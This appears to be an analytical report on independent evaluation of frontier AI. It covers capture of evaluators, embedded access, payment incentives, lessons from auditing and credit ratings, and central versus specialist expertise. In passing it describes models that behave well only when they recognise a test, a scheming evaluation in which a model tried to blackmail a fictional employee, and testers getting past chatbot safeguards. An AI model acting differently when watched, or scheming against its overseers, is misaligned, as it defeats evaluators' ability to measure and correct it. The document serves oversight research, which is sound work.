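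Recognising a test can bias a model's result in either direction. That agent may have been willing to do harm because it thought nothing was real, so the test would have exaggerated the danger. A model might also behave well because it suspects that someone is watching. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test but misbehaves in 5 per cent of comparable cases in ordinary use. Two institutes each run 1,000 tests that the model recognises, and neither sees any misbehaviour. Each can report with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.3 per cent, using the usual approximation of 3/*n*. Their results are identical, but the true rate in ordinary use is more than sixteen times their upper limit.

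Comparing the two institutes' results would never expose this error. A proficiency test, in which evaluators examine the same known case, could expose it only if the case included a model deliberately built to behave differently under test. Records of the model's behavior after release could also expose it, if someone collects them.

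## Capture by the companies being evaluated

Capture occurs when an evaluator makes an error that benefits the developer and that the developer helped to cause. This distinguishes it from an error that two institutes share but that benefits nobody. Economists and political scientists have argued for more than fifty years about how common capture is, and their work mainly offers AI evaluation a standard of proof.

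### What would count as capture

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He attributed this to the size of the groups involved. If a rule costs each of 100 million customers $5 a year and earns each of five companies $100 million, the companies will pay for lobbyists and most customers will never hear of the rule. Companies especially value rules that keep out rivals. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a new major airline since 1938.

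On this view, a company's support for regulation is not evidence of public spirit. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had basically agreed by July on a rough framework for regulating their own industry, including outside tests before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics fear the White House's unpublished review framework gives some companies a head start.

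But companies that sincerely believed their products were dangerous would also ask for outside tests. Hersey (2025), in a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, sees nearly the opposite motive and treats the laboratories' voluntary work with American and British testers as part of an effort to avoid strict rules. If the theory can explain a company's support for both strict and weak rules, it needs more evidence before we can accept it as the explanation for either.

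Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole made the theory more exact in a 1991 model with three parties: Congress, an agency and a firm. Congress doesn't know whether the firm's costs are low, but the agency sometimes finds out. A firm with low costs earns a surplus as long as Congress doesn't know, so when the agency has found out, the firm will pay it to keep quiet. The agency can hide its evidence but can't forge any.

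Let *L* be what the firm loses if the agency reports, and *s* what the agency gains by reporting. Favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, so a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + *k* dollars. The agency has no reason to sell its silence if

*s*(1 + *k*) ≥ *L*.

Suppose that publishing a flaw would cost a developer $50 million in delay (*L*), and that *k* is 4. An evaluator that cares only about money then stays honest if it gains at least $10 million by reporting (*s*), which is a large sum for a small non-profit. A government could raise *s* by rewarding accurate findings, or raise *k* by banning side contracts and job offers. It could also lower *L*, the approach Laffont and Tirole emphasised, for example by making a quick repair the usual consequence of a finding. A second evaluator would help too, because the developer gains little from the first one's silence if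 another will report the same flaw.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought that scholars used the word "capture" too freely. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that others can challenge;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the shift.

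Good evidence that an AI evaluator had been captured might be a draft that called a safeguard inadequate, a message in which the developer asked for softer wording, and a final report that dropped the criticism without a technical reason. Having a former laboratory employee on the evaluator's staff would be a risk factor, because it shows an opportunity for influence but doesn't show that the findings were affected. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation, so a weakly captured evaluator may still be worth having.

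### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Capture became a more pressing concern in September 2026, when the largest laboratories invited evaluators in. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment. An embedded evaluator usually works in the developer's offices and has access to its internal systems, documents and staff.

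On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement with four safety measures. One encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could choose a friendly auditor, pay it, limit what it sees and still comply.

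Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether outside checkers are paid by the organisation or answerable to it, "even when they work inside its building". A developer gains less from capturing an evaluator than from capturing a regulator, because it can ignore an evaluator's findings. But a favourable report can still reassure customers, investors and legislators.

### Payment

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners, as Anthropic (2025) had announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group the previous December, along with plans to train about 30,000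 Accenture staff on Claude models.

Accenture therefore has a reason to want Claude to look safe, regardless of what it earns from the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the laboratory it assesses, and this arrangement fails that condition. But the arrangement doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Accenture had not yet published a finding that anyone could compare with the evidence, and a large firm also has a reputation to protect.

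Anthropic has, perhaps unintentionally, created a useful comparison for studying how payment affects evaluators. It has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, and by mid-October it had given employee-level access to a team of six from METR, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. If Faculty and METR examined the same safeguards, and one consistently judged them more severely, that would be initial evidence about the effect of payment, though METR may also be stricter for other reasons.

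Financial incentives can weaken an evaluation even when no developer has captured the evaluator. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a private benchmark maker that receives only a fraction *α* of the value a valid test has for society, so it invests too little in validity. Suppose an investment of *I* produces a social value of 20√*I*. Social value minus investment is highest at *I* = 100, but the private maker chooses 100*α*². If it receives half the value, it invests 25, a quarter of the best amount. The resulting test might well be too easy, which would suit developers even though none of them had asked for it. A weak test is therefore poor evidence of capture unless there is also evidence of what the developer did.

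### Access that a developer can withdraw

Most of the better-known evaluators are non-profits, and they depend on developers more for access than for fees. The Reuters investigation *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* provides the best evidence so far of how this affects a report. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The work took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

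OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

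This comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than anything known about Accenture, because the evaluators say that a concern about access affected the text. It still falls short, because nobody has shown that a conclusion changed or that OpenAI threatened to withhold access. METR and Redwood were also worried about developers in general, and their candour makes the influence easier to discount.

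Even an unselfish evaluator can come under this pressure. Suppose that each visit to a laboratory averts 10 units of harm and has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. The expected value of future visits is 10(0.9 + 0.9² + …), or 90 units. If blunt wording raises the chance of exclusion by 20 percentage points, it reduces that value by 18 units on average. An evaluator who cares only about the public would therefore soften the wording unless bluntness itself averted more than 18 units of harm. If the evaluator had a legal right of access, blunt wording would not put future visits at risk.

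The laboratories and the evaluators have also disagreed over who controls publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control because they feared embedded staff might carry secrets to rivals. Talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full texts and said it redacts confidential information.

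Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, so a request for control is not by itself evidence of bad intent. But the same fact can be both a secret and a safety problem. For example, a rival could copy the way a company monitors its own agents, and the public has an interest in whether that monitoring works. Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is also awkward because it gives the company the most control over a newcomer, which wants to be invited back and has no record of independence.

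On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research and Transluce, which also evaluate models, and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access:

| Evaluator | Agreed work | Limits |
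|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with two public reports on whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models |
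| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This gives OpenAI a good deal of power over awkward testimony, though Apollo may disclose a refusal to confirm and explain how it limits its conclusions.

A developer could find it easier to influence an evaluation by keeping the evaluator away from a weak area than by asking for changes to the report. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and METR had asked to analyse internal incidents. The limited scope would meet the standard for capture if documents showed that OpenAI excluded an area because it expected bad findings. Limited staff time or security concerns would be innocent reasons for excluding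 it, and the public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Movement of staff

Evaluation bodies and laboratories recruit from the same small pool of people. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist at UK AISI. An evaluator who hopes to be hired by a laboratory may avoid offending it, but may also work harder and find more in order to impress it.

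Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit analysts who later joined a company they rated had inflated its ratings shortly before they moved. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left for private law firms had generally pursued tougher cases beforehand. This may be because a rated company benefits directly from a lenient analyst, while a law firm wants someone who has shown skill in difficult cases. An AI evaluator who hopes to join the developer they are assessing looks more like the credit analyst.

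The best-documented recent case in AI runs against the usual suspicion that evaluators who join a company will side with it. A joint paper from July 2025 listed Tomek Korbak at UK AISI and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them and a third employee in October 2026. According to CNBC, OpenAI accused the three of violating its policies on sensitive information, but Balesni and Korbak believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

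The two men and OpenAI disagree about whether the company punished former evaluators on its staff for helping their old colleagues learn more, or enforced an ordinary rule about confidential material. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Embedded evaluators depend on such conversations, so in either case the dismissals may reduce what they learn, even if no evaluator changes a finding.

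Past employment doesn't seem to have made METR reluctant to criticise. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the small sample and vague questions in a staff survey, and to an argument that overlooked a possible acceleration of AI research. METR published the review in May, and by October Anthropic had invited it inside with employee-level access. This doesn't easily fit the simple claim that critics lose their access, but one case can't show how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that found something worse.

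*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests cooling-off periods as one way to protect a developer's secrets. A contract written for that purpose would keep an evaluator from moving to a rival laboratory, whereas one meant to prevent capture would keep the evaluator from taking a job at the laboratory they had just assessed. A long ban would lead some good researchers to avoid evaluation altogether.

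### Shared assumptions

Evaluators may favour a company because they think like its staff. In the book by Carpenter and Moss, the legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" and traces it to shared identity, status and personal relationships. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that evaluators and laboratory employees often share social networks and schools of thought about AI risk. They fear a "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny.

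A dispute in 2025 shows how hard it is to tell who benefits from a shared assumption. That July, UK AISI published a critique of "scheming" evaluations, which test whether a model will secretly work against its users or developers. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports the institute's complaints that many such tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and encouraged exaggerated conclusions. In one well-known example, Anthropic's researchers closed off a model's other options until it tried to blackmail a fictional employee. Researchers both inside and outside the laboratories had accepted such methods.

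Those tests were biased towards alarm, whereas capture would normally produce reassurance. Companies could still benefit from alarming results, which might advertise how powerful a model is or help large companies argue for rules that small ones can't afford. But evidence would be needed that a company promoted the methods for that reason. One critic of the tests was a researcher at Google DeepMind, which makes a common industry plan less likely. The episode also shows that an evaluation body can challenge its own field's assumptions.

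Kalkar and colleagues' stronger argument is that a field focused on catastrophic risk lets developers set its agenda. But researchers were writing about catastrophic AI risk before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and some of the people they influenced later joined companies while others became evaluators. Developers and evaluators may therefore share an agenda because both drew on this earlier work. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that evaluators dropped a subject under pressure from developers, or that developers gave access only to evaluators who avoided that subject.

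### A simulated market with a captured evaluator

Real cases rarely show what the same market would have looked like with an independent evaluator. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) attempts this comparison by simulating six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, four types of funder, a media outlet and 51 groups of customers. The simulation runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. Either language models or fixed rules can make decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders.

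In the captured version, the evaluator is a company that sells advantages to the developers it scores. A developer can pay to submit several versions of a model in each round and keep the best score. Each extra submission costs 0.05 units of its research budget. Developers that pay also get early information about a new benchmark's hidden scoring, which moves their beliefs about it 70 per cent of the way to the truth. Two developers with rich parent companies receive an allowance of 2.0 units for submissions, two others get 0.5 and 0.3, and the last two get nothing.

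Repeated submissions raise a score even if the model doesn't improve. If scores have an average of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ*, Dave and colleagues approximate the expected best of *N* as

*μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*).

With ten submissions this gives *μ* + 2.15*σ*. The approximation is rough when there are few submissions, and the true figure for ten independent, normally distributed scores is about *μ* + 1.54*σ*. Dave and colleagues cite a real example in which Meta privately tested 27 variants on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

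They ran the version with language models twice, each time alongside a matched run with an independent evaluator. The captured evaluator made these differences:

| Measure | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between published scores and customer satisfaction | +0.011 | +0.008 |
| Average share of developers' budgets spent on safety | −0.009 | −0.012 |
| Market share of Apex, a developer backed by venture capital | +0.069 | +0.093 |
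| Apex's own safety share | −0.022 | −0.022 |
| Market concentration | −0.019 | −0.039 |

Market concentration here is the sum of the squared market shares, which is higher when a few companies dominate. It fell in both pairs but rose by 0.041 in 30 runs with fixed rules, though a result this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Dave and colleagues claim only a direction for the score gap and leave the disagreement over concentration open, which is as much as two pairs can support.

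The simulation's assumptions are a bigger limitation than its small sample. The evaluator is given advantages to sell, such as extra attempts and early information, and Dave and colleagues removed the usual delay in reporting results, which makes the effect as large as possible. The simulation therefore explores what might happen if an evaluator sold these advantages. Because the simulated evaluator never softens a verdict to keep a customer, the simulation provides no evidence about how often payment leads to lenient findings.

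### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment with factories in India provides much better evidence on payment. Since 1996, Gujarat had required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

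They took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 to the new system, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, above the usual market price.
3. Independent technical staff returned to some of the plants to repeat the auditor's measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
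4. In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

At the end, the researchers also measured pollution independently at plants in both groups.

Auditors under the old system reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, fine solid matter in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of their readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80 per cent.

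Some auditors worked in both groups at once. They reported more truthfully about plants in the new system than about plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The experiment also comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. The law defined a correct report, the back-checks showed that auditors departed from it, and the experiment showed that the terms of hiring caused much of that departure. The evidence of intent is less direct, but plants had an obvious reason to prefer auditors who produced passing figures.

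Plants also polluted less under the new system. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the old one, mainly because the worst polluters cut their emissions. This matters because more honest reports are of limited use if nobody acts on them. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close and seemed to concentrate its penalties on extreme violations, so a plant with very high emissions had good reason to reduce them once the regulator could see them.

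The experiment tested the four changes together, so its results don't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks or higher fees. Some of the conditions would also be difficult to reproduce in AI. There are only a few qualified evaluators, so a developer would soon meet the same one again, whoever made the assignment. No body that tests frontier models in the United States or Britain can order a closure, and evaluators have no agreed instrument like those used to measure particulates.

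The last difference makes back-checks harder to interpret. Suppose two honest evaluators each measure a model with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 5√2, or about 7.1, so an overseer who wants to accuse honest evaluators no more than 5 per cent of the time must ignore any gap below 13.9 points. If an evaluator dishonestly shifts a score by 10 points, a single back-check would detect it only about 29 per cent of the time. If the evaluator shifts every score by 10 points, the average gap over ten back-checks would reveal it more than 99 per cent of the time.

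But a persistent gap could also come from an honest difference in harness, like the one between the British and American results on SQuAD2.0. The overseer would have to repeat the test with the evaluator's own code before alleging dishonesty.

### Credit ratings, audit fees and a pooled fund

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors paid for these ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging the borrowers that issued the bonds. A 2012 paper by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the ratings that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave to the same bonds. In the early 1970s, Moody's already charged issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Standard & Poor's ratings were lower on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to about the level of Moody's.

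That is good evidence that payment affected ratings, though a higher rating isn't necessarily a wrong one. The system did far more damage before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks sought top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the rating it wanted from one agency could go to another. Ratings of ordinary companies proved much more reliable. One difference was that a few banks brought the agencies a great deal of mortgage business, so losing one of them meant losing substantial revenue. Evaluators of frontier AI also have only a few large customers.

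In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to such securities. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never set up the system. Opponents argued that an agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. Both objections apply to AI evaluators, but an assignment system can address the first by giving more work to those who do well in back-checks.

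Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund for independent verification organisations. Developers would pay compulsory fees into it on a sliding scale, and an administrator, governed separately from the body that licenses evaluators, would choose and pay the evaluator. Evaluators would submit plans for each job, and a committee would judge whether the plans were technically adequate before comparing their costs. If several evaluators qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

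The fund would pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Part of the fund would be held in reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block its use. This reserve could pay for back-checks like those in Gujarat.

The proposal draws on the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in the United States, but goes further. A compulsory fee on listed companies funds the PCAOB and protects its income. An audit committee of independent directors must choose each company's auditor. But the company still hires and pays that auditor, so the auditor's conflict of interest largely remains.

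| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | Who chooses it | Independent recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | None as a routine |
| Gujarat, new system | A central pool | A random draw | Back-checks |
| Issuer-paid credit ratings | The issuer | The issuer | None as a routine |
| Audits of listed US companies | The company | The company's audit committee | PCAOB inspection of some audits |
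| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled |
| Pooled fund for AI | Developers, through compulsory fees | A committee | Random, high-risk and complaint-driven reviews |

A pooled fund would probably be affordable. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in computing credits. Inquiries of that size into 30 frontier releases a year would use $12 million in credits. Salaries would add to this, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of developing the models.

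Industry could still influence the fund's rules. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992 and can't choose their reviewers. But the law behind the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals, including deadlines, with the industry. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data. An AI fund that had to renegotiate its budget with developers could face similar pressure to work quickly.

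Pooling also doesn't guarantee access. If a developer can refuse to admit the assigned evaluator, it can veto the choice, and the evaluator again has a reason to please the developer. The fund would need to be backed by a legal duty on developers to grant access, which Kalkar and colleagues also want.

### Closeness and independence

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need to be close to developers because outsiders can't see some risks. A tester who sends questions to a finished model can't see whether the company's monitoring software detects misbehavior by an internal agent, or whether anyone reads the alerts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An outsider with access only to the public model could not have found them.

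The OpenAI break-in supports the same argument. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Embedded evaluators might have missed that significance too, but they would have had a chance to ask about the traffic. They could also have started work sooner after the attack, because they would already have known the systems and agreed terms of access. METR and Redwood could not question the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

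Bank supervision shows how working closely with a company can make evaluators less independent. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept teams of examiners at large banks, and after the financial crisis it asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to look into what its supervisors had missed. His 2009 report described excessive deference to the banks and a reluctance to speak up. One person he interviewed claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks of starting work. These examiners had legal powers that METR lacks and still deferred to the banks, so a right of access isn't enough to keep evaluators independent.

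Kalkar and colleagues have a related worry that embedded evaluation makes evaluation on the developer's terms seem normal and focuses attention on questions that interest developers. Their concern is reasonable for the agreements of 2026, in which the companies chose the evaluators and set much of the scope. It is a weaker argument against having evaluators work on site, because a legislator could change who chooses them and who sets the scope without removing them.

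American nuclear inspectors work on site but have more independence. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have offices at each power plant, and federal rules require the operator to give them immediate access. The government employs them and moves them to another site after seven years at most. Fees from the industry cover most of the commission's budget, but a plant can't choose its inspector or stop paying because it dislikes a report. Inspectors may still defer to the plant, but these arrangements remove several favours it could offer or withdraw.

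AI evaluators could copy part of this before any law requires it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers have only a narrow right to redact and that they give reasons when they refuse access. An evaluation body could also divide the work, so that an embedded team collects the evidence and colleagues who have never worked at the laboratory judge its severity. The second team would know less about the context and sometimes misread the evidence, but its members would have no friends at the laboratory. If the body kept both teams' drafts, anyone investigating capture later could see where they disagreed.

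## Expertise: a central expert body or specialists in each domain

Breyer thought that better experts, working together, could fix most of the failures he had described. He wanted a small group of career civil servants charged with making American risk regulation coherent. Pildes and Sunstein (1995), in *Reinventing the Regulatory State*, describe the career path he had in mind. A few officials would rotate through executive, legislative and administrative offices that deal with health and the environment. They would also belong to a central team that compares programmes and sets priorities across agencies.

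The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, already reviewed agencies' rules. According to Zubler's review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Breyer wanted a body much like OIRA, but with more authority, staff and scientific knowledge.

### How the group would work

Breyer proposed giving the group jurisdiction across agencies to cure tunnel vision. An official who deals only with asbestos can compare a strict asbestos rule with a lenient one, but has no reason to compare either with vaccination. Stein repeats Breyer's figures for both in *Building a Better Bureaucrat*. A ban on various asbestos building products would have cost $250 million and saved seven or eight lives over 13 years, while screening and vaccination might save a life for $50,000 to $70,000. At $70,000 each, $250 million would save about 3,570 people. But the group couldn't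 simply have moved the money, because builders and their customers would have paid for much of the ban, and the group would have had no claim on what they saved if the ban were dropped.

To prevent random agenda selection, the group would draw up the ranked list of risks that Breyer found missing. Some insulation from politics would let it keep radon near the top of the list even when news coverage was mostly about river pollution.

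Shared methods would reduce inconsistency. Victor Flatt, reviewing *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, describes a body that could standardize how agencies respond to particular types of risk, such as cancer, and how they handle scientific uncertainty. Two agencies that started from the same rat study would then reach the same estimate of the danger to people.

Breyer also wanted the group to have prestige and authority, so that agencies would follow it and talented people would join. He hoped a record of competence would gradually win the public's trust and so weaken the cycle of fear and overreaction. His example was the military, which Americans still trusted highly after confidence in other public institutions had collapsed.

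### Whose values the experts would apply

The plan met hostility at Breyer's 1994 confirmation hearings, where the chairman, Joseph Biden, called him "presumptuous and elitist". In his opening statement (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Nomination of Stephen G. Breyer to Be an Associate Justice*, 1995), Biden criticised a wider movement to settle legal questions by economics. He argued that Americans knowingly put other values first, for instance when they spend heavily to save the lives of people over 80.

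Pildes and Sunstein make a more exact version of this objection. They cite evidence that the public may be willing to spend three times as much to prevent a death from cancer as to prevent an instant death. Suppose one rule would prevent 10 cancer deaths and another, at the same cost, would prevent 20 instant deaths. An expert who counts every death equally prefers the second rule by 20 to 10. If each cancer death counts three times, the first rule is better by 30 to 20, and scientific evidence can't establish which weight is right.

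Breyer replied that people mainly want to save more lives rather than fewer, so the existing system doesn't reflect their real judgement. Pildes and Sunstein think this is partly true but far too simple, because people also care whether a risk is voluntary, irreversible or fairly shared. On the question of control, Breyer argued that a single group would replace many separate decisions with a few policy choices and publish its criteria, making it easier for Congress and the public to see what the government was doing. This is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but it doesn't settle who should choose the criteria.

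Flatt argues that some of what Breyer calls problems are really policies that reflect other values, and he disputes Breyer's example of the New Hampshire dump. He says that all children swallow some soil from their hands, that southern New Hampshire is fairly densely populated, and that a swamp may attract children. If they played there whenever the weather allowed, the number of days would be closer to the 245 a year in the stricter clean-up standard than to 70. Breyer knew the case from a 40,000-page record, and Flatt accepts that the clean-up may have been a poor use of money. But Breyer's complaint depended on predicting where children would play, and toxicologists have no special skill at that.

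### Why politicians might not let it last

Noll (1996), in *Reforming Risk Regulation*, doubted that elected officials would tolerate Breyer's group, because he thought the incoherence of risk regulation served a political purpose. In his account, politicians can't judge the technical details, so they design agencies that respond when some group cares enough to mobilise. They do this by deciding who can start a case, who may take part, and who has the burden of proof. For example, the FDA must show that a natural toxin in food is hazardous before limiting it, but a drug company must show that its new drug is safe and effective.

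A system of this kind reproduces the public's inconsistent fears. If an expert body refused a protection that frightened voters demanded, the voters would blame their representatives, who would eventually curb the body. Noll's argument is theoretical, and some expert institutions that regularly disappoint voters, such as central banks, have lasted for decades. But central banks rarely have to tell a particular town that its fear of cancer doesn't justify a clean-up.

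Noll's own remedy was to give agencies more resources to find risks before the public becomes alarmed, and to have them publicise their findings, whether worrying or reassuring. This suits AI institutes, which can investigate and publish but cannot issue orders. The White House's instruction to CAISI to stop publishing assessments is more damaging than it may look, because such a body has few other ways to influence which risks people worry about.

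Stein raises a different objection, taken from the economist Ludwig von Mises. An official who judges badly does not lose money and learn from it, as a business owner does. Detailed rules sometimes produce absurd results, but they also keep officials under the control of elected representatives, so giving experts more freedom to use their judgement also makes it easier for them to misuse it.

### What experts may fail to see

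Experts with the same training can make the same mistakes. In 1993 the Carnegie Commission, a panel that studied American science policy, rejected proposals to put all federal risk assessment in one body. It thought centralisation would reduce a "healthy diversity of views about risk". Separate agencies that use different assumptions are inconsistent, but one may notice what the others have missed.

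Experts can also misunderstand why other people disagree with them. Pildes and Sunstein describe an experiment by the Public Agenda Foundation, which gathered panels of ordinary citizens in several cities to discuss solid waste and global warming. Participants completed a survey before and after watching balanced 15-minute videos and talking in groups of twelve. On many issues, their views moved very close to those of the experts. Where they still disagreed, the experts blamed a lack of understanding, but the participants had understood the facts and cared about different things.

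This evidence partly supports Breyer, because it suggests much public disagreement with experts would disappear if people had time and good information. It also undermines his pessimism about educating the public, though most people don't learn about risks by spending three hours with a moderator.

Williams (1995), reviewing Breyer's *Breaking the Vicious Circle* in *Risk Regulations and Its Hazards*, wrote that Breyer had almost ignored interest groups and that it was unclear how a team of technocrats, however brilliant, would neutralise them. Williams added that people with the necessary mix of skills were scarce and in high demand.

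### Money, staff and pay at CAISI and UK AISI

A shortage of experts is a bigger problem in AI than it was in Breyer's field, because the companies being evaluated compete for the same people and pay far more. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000). Many employees had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

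The ceiling for American federal employees on the ordinary pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, which is almost the same. Salary limits therefore probably explain little of the difference between the two institutes. Their budgets differ much more, but the press accounts don't all count the same thing:

| Account | What it compares | British funding relative to American |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | £360 million ($480 million) of government backing, with no period given, and about $10 million for CAISI in 2026 | 48 times, if divided directly |
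| Associated Press | The two institutes' budgets, with CAISI's at $10 million a year | About 8 times |
| Transformer | The two institutes' funding | Almost 6 times |

The ratio of 48 is almost certainly misleading because it compares UK AISI's funding over several years with CAISI's for a single year. If CAISI receives $10 million a year, the other two ratios, six and eight, imply that UK AISI receives $60 million to $80 million a year, so $480 million would last six to eight years. Those two ratios might differ because they use different years, exchange rates or estimates of CAISI's budget. All three comparisons come from journalists rather than official accounts, so it is safest to conclude only that UK AISI has several times as much money as CAISI.

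CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would cover only 50 people if each cost $200,000 in pay and overheads, and would leave nothing for computing. The computing credits for one inquiry like METR's into the Hugging Face break-in would use 4 per cent of that budget.

UK AISI's larger budget has paid for skilled testers. The New York Times reports that they got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested. But the institute concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. It mostly employs experts in a few fields, while Breyer wanted people who could compare risks across many. It also can't tell a health regulator how to weigh a model's errors.

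### One central evaluator, many specialists or both

A central evaluator makes good use of scarce experts. A team that tests every frontier model learns which techniques bring out hidden abilities, and it can apply the same test harness to all of them. It is less likely to know that hospital staff skip a certain warning, or that a railway signaller has only seconds to overrule a bad suggestion. Any mistake in its method will also affect every domain.

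Specialists at health, finance and transport regulators know these details, and the regulators often have legal powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack. But each regulator would have to hire engineers who can test a frontier model. If 20 regulators each needed five, they would need 100 people, as many as UK AISI's entire staff. Each regulator would probably also build its own test harness and get a different score for the same model.

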